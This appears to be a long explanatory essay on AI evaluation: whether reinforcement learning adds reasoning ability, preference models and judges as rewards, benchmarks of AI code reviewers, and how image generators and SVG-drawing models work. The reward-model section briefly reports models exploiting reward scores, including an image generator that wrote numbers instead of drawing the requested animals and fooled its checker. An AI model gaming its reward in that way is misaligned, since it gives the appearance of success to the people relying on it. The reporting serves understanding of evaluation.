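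Wen and colleagues reply that a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Guessing is a serious concern on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. They therefore had another model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

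Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the other half use unsound reasoning, which does so 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Sound attempts then have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.49, or +0.61, and unsound ones −0.61, so training favours sound reasoning on average. But an unsound attempt that reaches the right answer still receives +0.82, the same as a sound attempt that does. In their training run, the model came to answer nearly all the easier training problems correctly, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

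Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and checked some solutions by hand. Of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that a base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same was true of five of the six AIME problems they could judge. This is good evidence that base models do more than guess, but it covers few problems. Wen and colleagues' larger test depends on a model that sometimes misjudges the reasoning.

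Whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't probably depends on the task. Cheng and colleagues reproduced Yue's result on the AIME with their 7-billion-parameter model: the base model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. The base of their 32-billion-parameter model never caught up, and both trained models could solve zebra puzzles that their base models couldn't. More random sampling also helped the trained models when they were given many attempts, so part of the narrowing after training comes from how researchers sample answers.

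In familiar mathematics, much of the ability does seem to exist before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues trained a small mathematics-focused Qwen model on only eight problems, and its MATH-500 score rose by about 30 points. Eight problems are too few to teach that much mathematics. A Llama model trained on eight problems gained 11 points. It learned to answer the training problems within 55 updates, compared with 302 for the Qwen model, but its reasoning often didn't support its answers.

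In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, while *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) disputes that rewarding right answers ensures sound reasoning. The distinction matters less to a user who wants one good answer. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is useless to them unless something can pick out the one success, so training that raises the rate to nine in ten is as useful to them as a new ability. Greater reliability could also lead to new abilities, because a model that has become reliable at the easier steps may start to solve harder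 problems occasionally, and further training can then reinforce those successes.

### Rewards without an answer key

Karpathy thinks reinforcement learning could eventually work for writing too. He says almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, for example by using a panel of language models as judges, and that the question is how easy this is to do.

Preference models are the oldest of these substitutes. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), the researchers use exact answers and test cases where they can, and a preference model for search tasks. The preference model gives each response a score s, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer A to B:

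P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. During training, the score serves as the reward.

This improves conversation. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the chat run scored 61.2% on AlpacaEval, another test of conversation, compared with 29.9% for the run with mathematics and an answer check. A public model trained with 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3%, so more training of that kind wouldn't have closed the gap. The preference model did encourage longer replies, but most of its advantage on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting. However, a language model marks both tests, and it may reward some of the same features as the preference model.

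A preference model's score only predicts what people like, and training favours whatever raises that score. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) warns that models can exploit such scores and that the scores become unreliable on unfamiliar material. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large preference model in place of people and trained smaller preference models to copy its judgments. When they trained a language model to raise a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

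A judge model that reasons before it gives a score should be harder to fool. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* trains such judges and finds that they help only if they are considerably better at assessing answers than the model being trained is at producing them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reasoning judges worked better than judges that don't reason. Training with them produced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that beat several frontier models at creative writing on a version of Arena-Hard. It would be surprising if such a small model really wrote better. Arena-Hard is scored by a model, so the Llama model may have learned what such judges reward instead.

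Rubrics split the judgment into smaller questions. For an explanation of opportunity cost, a judge might check whether it defines the term, whether it gives an example, and whether the example is right. The reward is the share of these items the explanation satisfies. Such questions are easier to answer consistently than "is this good?", but any quality missing from the list adds nothing to the reward. Fable's first version of the Auden course was joyless, yet it would have passed a rubric that covered only accurate facts and complete lessons.

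For image generators, the reward can come from a model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture, or from one that checks whether the picture matches the prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) tried both, and the pictures became more attractive and matched the prompts more closely. But when the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals, and the checking model accepted it.

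Better checkers would help train models to make images, and some requests, such as three clocks showing 2:35, have a definite right answer. But the checker has to look at the picture, and models still misjudge positions and miscount objects, as Humanity's First Exam showed. If a model judging pictures of mugs miscounts them, training will reward some pictures with the wrong number and penalise some with the right one.

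## How good are language models at code review?

Code review combines several jobs, and language models are much better at some of them than at others. It ought to be one of their best tasks, because training data and automatic rewards both favour code.

Programmers working on the same program usually submit each change as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add and remove, and a colleague reviews it before it is added to the program. The reviewer has to understand the change, find defects, judge whether the change fits the rest of the program and serves its purpose, and write comments the author can act on. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists other aims of review that have little to do with bugs, such as teaching junior programmers and spreading knowledge of how the program is built.

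GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer as part of its Copilot coding assistant, illustrates the job with a change to a store of product data. The example appears in 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*. A simplified version might look like this, with a minus sign for removed lines and a plus sign for new ones:

```diff
  def get_product(product_id):
-     return database.load(product_id)
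+     product = cache.get(product_id)
+     if product is None:
+         product = database.load(product_id)
+         cache.set(product_id, product, ttl=300)
+     return product
```

The new code keeps a copy of each product in a cache so the program doesn't have to query the database every time. The `ttl` (time to live) sets how long the copy lasts. The programmer set it to 300, intending five minutes, but the cache uses milliseconds, so every copy disappears after 0.3 seconds. Nothing crashes and customers see the right products, so the mistake is easy to miss.

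A good reviewer might write: "`ttl` is in milliseconds, so entries expire after 0.3 seconds instead of five minutes, and most requests will still go to the database. Use `ttl=300_000`." The code's author can check that claim and fix the line in a minute. A vague comment like "Consider reviewing the cache settings" would point to the right area, but the author would have to find the bug again.

Because of a second bug, when someone renames a product, the program updates the database but leaves the old name in the cache. Hardly anyone will notice while cached copies last only 0.3 seconds, but once the programmer fixes the first bug, customers may see the old name for up to five minutes.

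### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects. A tool makes 30 comments, and 26 of them each identify a different defect. Its precision is 26/30, or 87%, and its recall is 26/100, or 26%. Most of the tool's comments are correct, but a programmer who relies on it to catch everything will miss 74 defects.

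Many benchmarks combine the two numbers into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tool in this example has an F1 of 40%. A tool with 26% precision and 87% recall would have the same F1 but would be very different to work with.

False alarms take time to rule out. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities in networking software by the security company Forescout. The researchers confirmed 99 of 312 candidates. The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and checking the candidates took about 80 more, or roughly a quarter of an hour each.

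A developer can trade precision for recall by changing how sure the tool must be before it comments. In GitHub's example, three AI reviewers read the cache change independently. All three reported the wrong time unit and two reported the outdated name. One also warned that the program would crash if a product didn't exist, which was a false alarm, because a file outside the change already handled missing products. The result depends on how many reviewers have to agree:

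| Votes needed | Comments published | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both bugs and the false alarm | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | Both bugs | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Only the wrong time unit | 100% | 50% |

Two votes is the best threshold for this change, but the best threshold for the next one may differ. GitHub's more expensive settings therefore replace the vote with another AI reviewer, which checks each finding and can open files outside the change.

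Using several reviewers raises recall because only one has to spot a bug. If each reviewer has probability p of spotting it, the chance that at least one of n independent reviewers does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 60%, the chance is 84% with two reviewers and 94% with three. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so the findings need a filter. But runs of the same model aren't independent, since they tend to miss the same bugs, and GitHub found that the benefit shrinks after the third run. GitHub now also combines models from different companies.

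### ReviewBench

GitHub published its own benchmark, ReviewBench, in October 2026. It has 219 pull requests, all from open-source projects. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) describe these as representative GitHub pull requests and say the list of true problems comes from more than one source.

On 11 October, Copilot's own "Balanced" setting ranked first of 28 entries on the leaderboard, with 87.8% precision and 26% recall, almost exactly the figures of the imaginary tool above. Foma (2026), an AI agent, queried the leaderboard and published a note about it.

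Around the start of December, GitHub reported that, with a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench, and a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. These results aren't directly comparable with October's recall figure, which was less than half as high. The October figure covers all confirmed issues, while the later ones cover only critical bugs, and $3 is well above what a typical Balanced review costs. The gain from combining models is small for a benchmark of this size, and may amount to a dozen or so bugs.

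GitHub also tested updated versions of its Lite and Balanced settings, and a new, more thorough one called Max, on real pull requests. Pogorelec gives these results:

| Setting | AI reviewers | Filter | Issues caught (estimate) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4 | Vote | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | 3 | Another AI reviewer | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
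| Max | 8 | Another AI reviewer | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

The tests of Lite and Balanced covered 1.4 million pull requests, and those of Max covered 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so Max's results aren't strictly comparable with the others. Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. The recall estimates are less certain because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a million live pull requests, and the total probably leaves out bugs that no person or tool has noticed.

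These scores measure whole systems rather than models alone, and a system's designers decide how much it reports. Lite and Balanced leave just over one comment per review on average, and Max leaves about two. If a change has five real problems and the tool reports only the worst, its recall is 20% even if the model found all five. Low recall on ReviewBench may therefore partly reflect a decision not to bother programmers with minor problems.

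ReviewBench's results also call for caution, because GitHub built the test, used it to develop its product, and came first in it. The list of true problems could favour GitHub too. Using several sources should make the list more complete than human comments alone, but if some of those sources are the tools under test, each tool gets credit for finding the problems it put on the list. Bugs that every source missed don't count against any tool, so the real recall of the October entry is probably below 26%.

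### Why benchmarks disagree

Every seller of AI code reviewers seems to have a benchmark that it wins. DeepSource, itself a vendor, gives the example of Greptile in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. Greptile reported 82% recall for its own tool on 50 test items from five projects. When its competitor Augment Code ran a test on the same five projects, Greptile scored 45%. With 50 items, chance could easily shift a score of 82% by ten points, but hardly by 37, so the two companies must have differed in what they counted as a bug or as catching one.

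The AI company Martian publishes a more independent test, the *code review benchmark*. It uses 50 pull requests from five open-source projects, each with a human-verified list of issues that a reviewer should catch. A language model compares each tool's comments with the list. CodeAnt AI, which sells one of the tools, reproduces a leaderboard that appears to come from Martian. On that leaderboard, GitHub Copilot has 26.6% precision and 53.3% recall, nearly the reverse of its results on ReviewBench.

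The versions of Copilot probably differed, but the same comments could produce both results. Suppose the tool that made 30 comments, 26 of them correct, is scored against a benchmark that lists only 15 of the 100 real defects, the ones human reviewers happened to mention. If the tool found 8 of the 15, its recall is 8/15, or 53%. Its precision is 8/30, or 27%, because the other 18 correct comments count as false alarms. A short list like this makes the tool look more thorough but less reliable than a complete list would.

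Human comments are also hard to use as an answer key because many don't identify a defect. When LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, built a separate benchmark also called ReviewBench, it found that many of the original comments were minor quibbles or questions. It kept only those that identified a real, checkable issue introduced by the change.

Older systems scored low on academic tests. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, collected 1,000 pull requests, verified them by hand and gave the models the full context of each project. The best system had an F1 of about 19%. Copilot's October figures on ReviewBench give an F1 of 40%, more than twice as high, but the tests are too different to show how much of the gap is progress.

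The c-CRAB benchmark turns issues from real pull requests into executable tests, and a review gets credit if acting on it makes the test pass, regardless of how its comments are worded. Vaughan (2026), in *The Code Review Agent Benchmark*, reports pass rates of 32.1% for Claude Code, 24.8% for Devin, 23.1% for PR-Agent and 20.1% for Codex. These rates may slightly understate the tools' ability, since Claude Code tended to suggest different fixes from the one the human reviewer had in mind, and a test written for one fix can reject another that works.

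Together, the four tools found 41.5% of the issues, only 9.4 points more than Claude Code found alone. This suggests that their findings overlap considerably, though Vaughan takes the combined result as a sign of very little overlap. The four would have found about 69% of the issues if their successes were independent, and practically all of them if there were no overlap. No tool found the other 58.5%, so a team can't reach high recall just by buying more review tools.

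A model may also have seen a test's bugs during training. Companies often test AI security reviewers on programs such as OWASP Juice Shop, which its developers made vulnerable on purpose to teach security. People have been publishing copies of these programs and their solutions for a decade. Harloff (2026), in *Your AI code reviewer may have already seen the answers*, cites a private test in which recall was as low as 32.5% on bugs the models hadn't seen. Harloff co-founded a security company, Dam Secure, and outsiders can't rerun the test, but the worry is reasonable because models do much better on familiar riddles than on altered ones.

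### What programmers do with the comments

Martian also runs a live benchmark that doesn't need a list of bugs. shmulc explains in *Stop “Vibe Merging”* that it collects recent pull requests that AI reviewers have commented on and checks whether the programmer fixed each issue or ignored it. The models can't have memorised such recent changes. But programmers sometimes ignore a correct warning because they are in a hurry, and sometimes make a pointless change because it is easier than arguing. The benchmark also can't count bugs that nobody mentioned.

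In 2015, Microsoft researchers analysed 1.5 million human review comments and found about a third of them not useful. They judged usefulness largely by whether a comment led to a change. GitHub's figure of 75% for Balanced measures something slightly different, whether the comment pointed to a real issue, but it suggests that a good AI reviewer wastes no more of a programmer's attention than colleagues do. But in a study of 3,109 pull requests, 12 of 13 AI reviewers had less than 60% useful signal in their comments.

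Human reviewers also disagree about which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the programmers who decide what goes into a project) judged 296 changes written by AI and, for comparison, 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. Their standards may have risen since those changes were accepted, but a benchmark that treats one reviewer's decision as correct will lower some tools' scores for judgments another reviewer would share.

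Human reviewers often don't read very closely. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 projects and found that 62% of approvals included no text. Changes of more than 1,000 lines got about a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones. Reviewsaur has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a product meant to make people read more carefully, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without writing anything. But 509 of the approvals came faster than anyone could have read the change.

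None of this evidence measures what share of bugs a human reviewer catches. To place a model's recall on the human scale that Morris and colleagues propose, we would need a group of programmers to review the same changes under the same conditions. A recall of 26% doesn't show that models are worse than people, because an ordinary reviewer with ten minutes and a long queue might catch a smaller share.

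Still, the best AI reviewers can fairly be called excellent in that most of their comments are right. A typical review takes minutes and costs between $0.19 and $7.90, depending on the setting. But these reviewers miss many bugs, so a programmer should take their comments seriously without assuming that code is sound just because they didn't comment on it.

### Which parts of the job suit a language model

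Finding the wrong time unit in the cache example is close to an ideal task for a language model. The input and the answer are both text, and the relevant facts (the changed line and the cache's documentation) fit easily into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall anything obscure. It can also check for the bug by storing an entry, waiting a second and trying to read it back. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) describes a wider set of command-line tools that Copilot uses to check the code it reviews.

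Running the code probably helps precision more than recall. It can expose a false alarm before the programmer sees it, but the model has to identify a possible bug before it can write a test for it.

Changes are harder to review when their correctness depends on code in other files. The warning about missing products was reasonable based on the changed lines alone, but a check elsewhere in the code made it wrong. A reviewer that can open other files can avoid this mistake if it knows where to look. The relevant code may also be in a different project, and in November 2026 GitHub announced that its review tool could draw on other repositories (*Copilot code review*, 2026). More access should reduce this weakness, though a large company may have thousands of files that could matter.

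A model can't discover what a team intended by searching if nobody wrote it down. Whether the outdated product name is a bug depends on what the shop needs. Showing an old name for five minutes may be harmless, but showing an old price for that long may not be, and the team may have settled the matter in a conversation. A colleague would remember or ask. A model could ask too, but a benchmark that removes questions from its answer key, as LangChain's does, gives it no credit for asking.

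Design is a weak point for some of the tools in c-CRAB. According to Vaughan, Devin missed design concerns and Codex reported too few problems with documentation and maintainability. In the cache example, an experienced reviewer might ask why the shop needs a cache at all, since speeding up one slow database query could solve the problem with less code. Once its bugs were fixed, the cache would pass every test, so automatic checks wouldn't show that it might be unnecessary.

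Some teams now divide the work this way. Foma quotes a team lead at Linear, a project-management software company, who has stopped reading changes line by line because agents do most of the search for bugs. He uses the time to check whether a change fits the system and solves the right problem. Foma objects that the best tool on the October leaderboard missed three of every four known issues, but accepts that the approach can be worthwhile, because no bug-finder would report a well-made solution to the wrong problem. The approach is safer for a team with a thorough test suite, which can catch some of the bugs that the agents miss.

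## Why can a model that reviews code well be poor at making images?

A language model reviews code by writing text. A photograph isn't text, so the system has to produce it by another method, and the quality of the picture depends largely on which method it uses.

### From a request to a picture

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a picture of a harbour at dusk. The language model can write drawing code, such as an SVG file, which a browser turns into shapes on the screen. It can also send a description to a separate image model and show the user the result. Or the network that reads the request can output the image itself, an approach researchers call native image generation.

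Claude writes drawing code, and users can download the results as .svg or .html files, according to Anthropic's *Visuals in Claude*.

ChatGPT makes images with a model that has its own name and version number, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* says developers can use the same technology as two models, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and the slower, more precise GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also treats these two as trained models in their own right. An image model with a separate name could still share a design with a chat model. In 2025, OpenAI introduced the first model in this line as image generation by GPT-4o, which was a chat model.

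Google's image models have Gemini names. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* points out that Nano Banana 2 is also Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. The name suggests native generation, but it doesn't show how much of the network the image model shares with the Gemini that writes code. In a Google demonstration that Willison quotes, Gemini 4 Carbon built a 3D game using reference pictures from Nano Banana, so one model wrote the code and another made the pictures.

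### How a diffusion model learns

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a real picture with its caption, add random noise to the picture, and have the network predict the noise. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, give the standard formula for the noisy picture:

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, written as a list of numbers, and ε is a list of random numbers of the same length. The step t runs from 0 to, say, 1,000. As t increases, ᾱ_t falls from 1 to 0, so noise gradually replaces the picture. On a common schedule, both square roots are about 0.71 at the halfway point.

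Take one number in the picture, 0.8, and suppose that the noise added to it is 1.0. Halfway through, the network receives 0.71 × (0.8 + 1.0), or about 1.27. From that number alone it can't tell a bright spot with a little noise from a dark one with a lot, so it has to use the surrounding numbers and the caption. If it predicts a noise of 0.9, its squared error is 0.01, and the picture it implies has a 0.9 where the real one has 0.8. The loss averages such errors over every number in the picture, and over many pictures and steps:

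L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The term ε_θ(x_t, t, c) is the network's prediction, given the noisy picture, the step and the caption c.

To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the image and the software removes a fraction of the predicted noise, until a clean picture remains. Zhou and colleagues used 250 steps. Many generators run the network twice per step, once with the caption and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. This makes the picture follow the caption more closely but doubles the computation.

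### Why an extra finger costs so little

Early image generators were notorious for drawing hands with six fingers, and the training loss helps explain why. Zhou and colleagues' standard setting divides a 256-by-256-pixel picture into 256 patches. In a picture of someone standing on a quay, one hand might fill only two patches, so an extra finger would add little to the loss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the network's average squared error is 0.10 in most patches but 0.20 in the two containing the hand, because it can't reliably predict how many fingers belong there. The average over the whole picture is then 0.1008. Reducing the hand's error to 0.10 would lower that average by 0.0008, while a 1% improvement in every patch would lower it by 0.0010. Slightly better water and sky can therefore reduce the error more than the right number of fingers would, just as slightly better wording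 can reduce a language model's error more than the correct name of the faulty variable.

Training also gives the network little practice at counting. Every training picture is a real one with noise added, so a typical hand already has five fingers. When the noise is light, the fingers are still visible, and the network can clean up each one without counting them. When the noise is heavy, no trace of them is left, and the prediction with the lowest expected error is a blurry average of the hands that could be there. The number of fingers matters mainly at intermediate noise levels. This loss also never scores a finished picture that the model has made by itself, so training doesn't penalize a sixth finger in such a picture.

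Training would penalize the error more in a close-up of a hand, and developers can add later training that does score finished pictures. The arithmetic shows only that the basic objective gives little weight to this sort of detail.

### One network for text and pictures

The simplest way to get a language model to produce images is to turn pictures into tokens. A separate network cuts a picture into patches and replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed list. The list had 16,384 entries in a system that Zhou and colleagues built for comparison. The language model then learns to predict these entries as it predicts words. This method loses detail because the listed entries only approximate the patches.

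Transfusion avoids the rounding by training one network on two objectives at once:

L = L_text + λ × L_diffusion

L_text is the usual next-token loss, L_diffusion is the noise-prediction loss, and λ, which Zhou and colleagues set to 5, controls the balance between them. Text tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, while the patches of an image can all attend to one another, since an image has no natural starting point.

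The finished model writes text one token at a time until it produces a marker that opens an image. The software then appends a block of pure noise, and the same network cleans it up step by step. The software then adds a closing marker and the model goes back to writing, so it can mix words and pictures in any order.

Trained on the same amount of data, Transfusion matched the token-based system's photorealism with about one thirty-fourth of the computation. Zhou and colleagues' largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.63 on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, compared with 0.55 for Stable Diffusion XL, a well-known image generator. Their model also scored 66.1% on a set of text benchmarks, matching Llama 1, a text-only model of the same size. Both abilities are modest by today's standards, but the 2024 experiment showed that one network could have both.

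### Skill without an output

The last layer of a language model produces one probability for each token in its vocabulary. Transfusion represents a small picture as a compressed list of 8,192 numbers, each of which can take any value. A text-only model has no output for such a list, so although Claude may have learned a lot about harbours and evening light, training has never adjusted its weights to correct errors in pictures it made.

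Once a network can output images, a new image skill can take little extra training. Zhou and colleagues trained Transfusion further on only 8,000 examples of edited pictures, each with an instruction such as removing the cupcake from a plate. The model hadn't been pretrained to turn one picture into another, yet it followed the editing instructions in the examples they checked by hand. That isn't a rigorous test, but it suggests that being unable to output images is a much bigger obstacle than lacking a particular image skill.

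The reverse case is even starker. Apart from the token-based system, every model in Zhou and colleagues' comparison could produce only text or only pictures. If a programmer gave Stable Diffusion the change to the product cache and asked for a review, it would return a picture, perhaps of a screen full of something like code. A text encoder does turn the prompt into numbers, so a little information about the code gets in, but nothing in the training rewarded finding a bug and the model has no way to write a comment. Its recall would be zero. (A newer image model that renders legible text could print a review inside a picture, and if it contains a capable language model, the review might even be correct.)

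### Drawing without looking

A language model that writes SVG can use much more of what it knows. This file draws a very plain harbour:

```svg
<svg viewBox="0 0 400 300" xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg">
  <rect width="400" height="180" fill="#f2a65a"/>
  <circle cx="300" cy="180" r="40" fill="#ffe0a3"/>
  <rect y="180" width="400" height="120" fill="#27496d"/>
  <path d="M80 190 h90 l-15 25 h-60 z" fill="#3b2a20"/>
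</svg>
```

The lines inside it draw an orange sky, a sun, dark blue water that covers the lower half of the sun, and the hull of a boat. Coordinates start at the top left corner, so if the model wrote 150 instead of 190 in the last shape, the boat would hang in the air. If it swapped the sun and the water, the whole sun would appear in front of the water. The file would still be valid either way, and a model that never sees the result has to catch such mistakes by arithmetic.

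SVG also limits the style of an image. The pumpkin drawing in Jalloh's *Claude Cannot Draw. Ask It for an SVG Instead* (2026) takes up 3,238 bytes, which is plenty for a pumpkin. But a photorealistic harbour has irregular detail everywhere, such as ripples, rust and haze, that a short list of shapes can't describe.

Willison tests new language models by asking for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026), he tried the same request at five levels of reasoning effort. At the lowest, Fable 5.1 answered in 24 seconds for 10 cents. At the highest, it took almost 14 minutes and cost $3.30, and produced the best pelican he had seen from any Anthropic model, with a leg on either side of the frame and a fish in the basket. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model corrected the drawing without looking at it. It worked out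 from the coordinates that the beak would run into the bird's helmet, and made the helmet smaller.

More effort doesn't always improve a model's drawings. When Willison tried Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its best drawing of a pelican on a bicycle came from the second-highest effort setting. The bicycle had a good frame, but the bird had odd fingers on the handlebars. At the highest setting, the model used 128,000 tokens thinking about the drawing and didn't produce one.

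A good pelican drawing is no longer a good sign of general ability either. Willison wrote in September that the connection seemed weaker than it had been in 2025. For instance, Meta's small model Muse Ember drew pelicans about as good as those of Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much. Gemini's pelicans have been excellent for some time, and Google is the only company he knows of whose staff have worked specifically on SVG. That fits Karpathy's view that models get good at what their developers care about.

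The designer Karo Zieminski found a similar mix of precision and unnoticed visual errors when she gave Fable 5.2 seven design tasks on the day of its release. In *I put Claude Fable 5.2 on the light table* (2026), she reports that it was best at whatever a grid can describe. On a poster, it placed every label on the edge of a column, as she had asked. It also built a letter S from two arcs with the same radius, but in the first version the letter's thick stroke hid the label giving that radius. The label was in the code, so nothing in the text would have revealed the problem. Zieminski says that sending back one screenshot fixes most errors of this kind. She judged the results by eye and had no other designs to compare them with.

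Robert Glaser automated the screenshot step with a loop in which a model renders its SVG as an image, inspects it and revises it until it judges the image good enough. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, thought Claude Opus 4.1 had the most interesting result of the first models Glaser tried. After four rounds it had added visible pedals, more spokes and a basket of fish. Glaser reports in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* that the later Opus 4.5 identified faults in its first attempt, including that the pelican was floating above the bicycle, its pouch was too small and its wings didn't reach the handlebars. It fixed several such faults, but a bicycle chain that appeared in the second version was missing from the third.

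This loop resembles running the program during a code review, but it is a weaker check because it depends on how the model interprets the image, and models often misjudge positions.

### A film with divided labour

claudia.gallery's four-minute music video *Fable* (November 2026) shows how people get around these limits. Its credits list Claude Fable 5.2 as writer, painter and director. The model wrote the lyrics, planned the shots and drew thirteen stage sets as SVG files in the style of cut paper. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst then rebuilt the sets as pop-up books and life-size stages, for a total of 61 stills. A video model, Seedance 2.5, turned the stills into moving shots, and the music model Suno supplied the song. The stills cost about $8 and the video about $202.

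Claude sent the other models only text and drawings made from text, so its lack of image output hardly mattered. The one serious mistake involved sound. Claude had to choose between fourteen recordings of the song without hearing any of them, and picked the one the human producer considered the worst. The producer chose another by ear, and most of the film had to be shot again to match it. Nobody complained about the pictures. This is a fan site's account of its own film, but the models clearly made something together that none of them could have made alone.

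### Which failures are over?

*GenEval* (2023), on which Transfusion scored 0.63, was for years the usual test for image generators. Its simple prompts specify things such as the number, colour or position of objects, and an object detector then checks the picture. When the test came out, the detector's judgements matched people's 83% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

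*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best score on GenEval rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. This probably understates the progress. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmark drift, in which the pictures improve while the automatic judge stays the same. On current models, GenEval's results differed from human judgment by as much as 17.7 percentage points.

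In *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making pictures follow prompts more closely, the researchers had GPT-5.5 recheck the 227 of the method's pictures that GenEval's detector had marked wrong. It judged 190 of them (84%) correct. If the same were true of a model that scores 0.90, its real score would be about 0.98. However, the researchers didn't recheck the pictures that had passed, and some of those may have been wrong. They used Kamath and colleagues' replacement, GenEval 2, as their main test.

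The best models have mostly stopped making the classic mistakes on short, simple prompts, such as swapping two objects' colours or drawing three cars instead of five. Short lettering has improved too. Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) credits Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, with handling text in images cleanly after years of trouble.

The same abilities still fail when the request is demanding. Hu and colleagues wrote 801 prompts that are meant to be as hard as possible but have checkable answers. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. In a strict score, a picture counts only if it meets every requirement:

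| Category | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | GPT-6 Astra, drawing in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and precision | 17.1% | 13.2% | 24.3% | 40.8% |
| Space and perspective | 11.2% | 18.4% | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Lettering | 41.5% | 30.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| Hidden calculations | 38.1% | 6.5% | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| All nine categories | 23.9% | 14.9% | 33.0% | 40.5% |

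Astra, a language model that draws by writing a web page, is far ahead of every image model on correctness, so when a picture has to be correct, a model that is good at code can make a better one. It can place 23 dice with a loop and check the total with a line of arithmetic. Its pictures look somewhat worse. An automatic judge rated their beauty at 4.6 out of 10, the same as Seedream 5.0 Pro, another leading image model, but below Nano Banana Pro at 5.1 and GPT-Image-2.5 at 5.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to the image models because Astra had internet access and some prompts involve current facts, such as today's air quality.

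Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, reword each request before GPT-Image-2.5 received it. If a request calls for dice that total 131, for example, the language model can work out that 16 sixes and 7 fives would do, and ask for those. Scores on requests that involved a hidden calculation rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, so most of those failures came from the reasoning rather than the drawing. Scores for space and perspective didn't rise, presumably because it is hard to describe in words where things should go. PromptEnhancer, a program written specially to reword prompts, made almost no difference overall.

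These scores are a poor guide to how well models handle everyday requests, since Hu and colleagues chose prompts that they expected to be difficult. On GenExam, a test based on school and university subjects, GPT-Image-2 reached 74.6% by a similarly strict standard. But the automatic marking in GenOlympiad seems sound. When a language model answered questions about the harder pictures directly, it agreed with people only 68% of the time. Hu and colleagues then had it draw a box around each object, or a line along the compass needle, and had a program count and measure. Agreement on the same questions rose to 92%.

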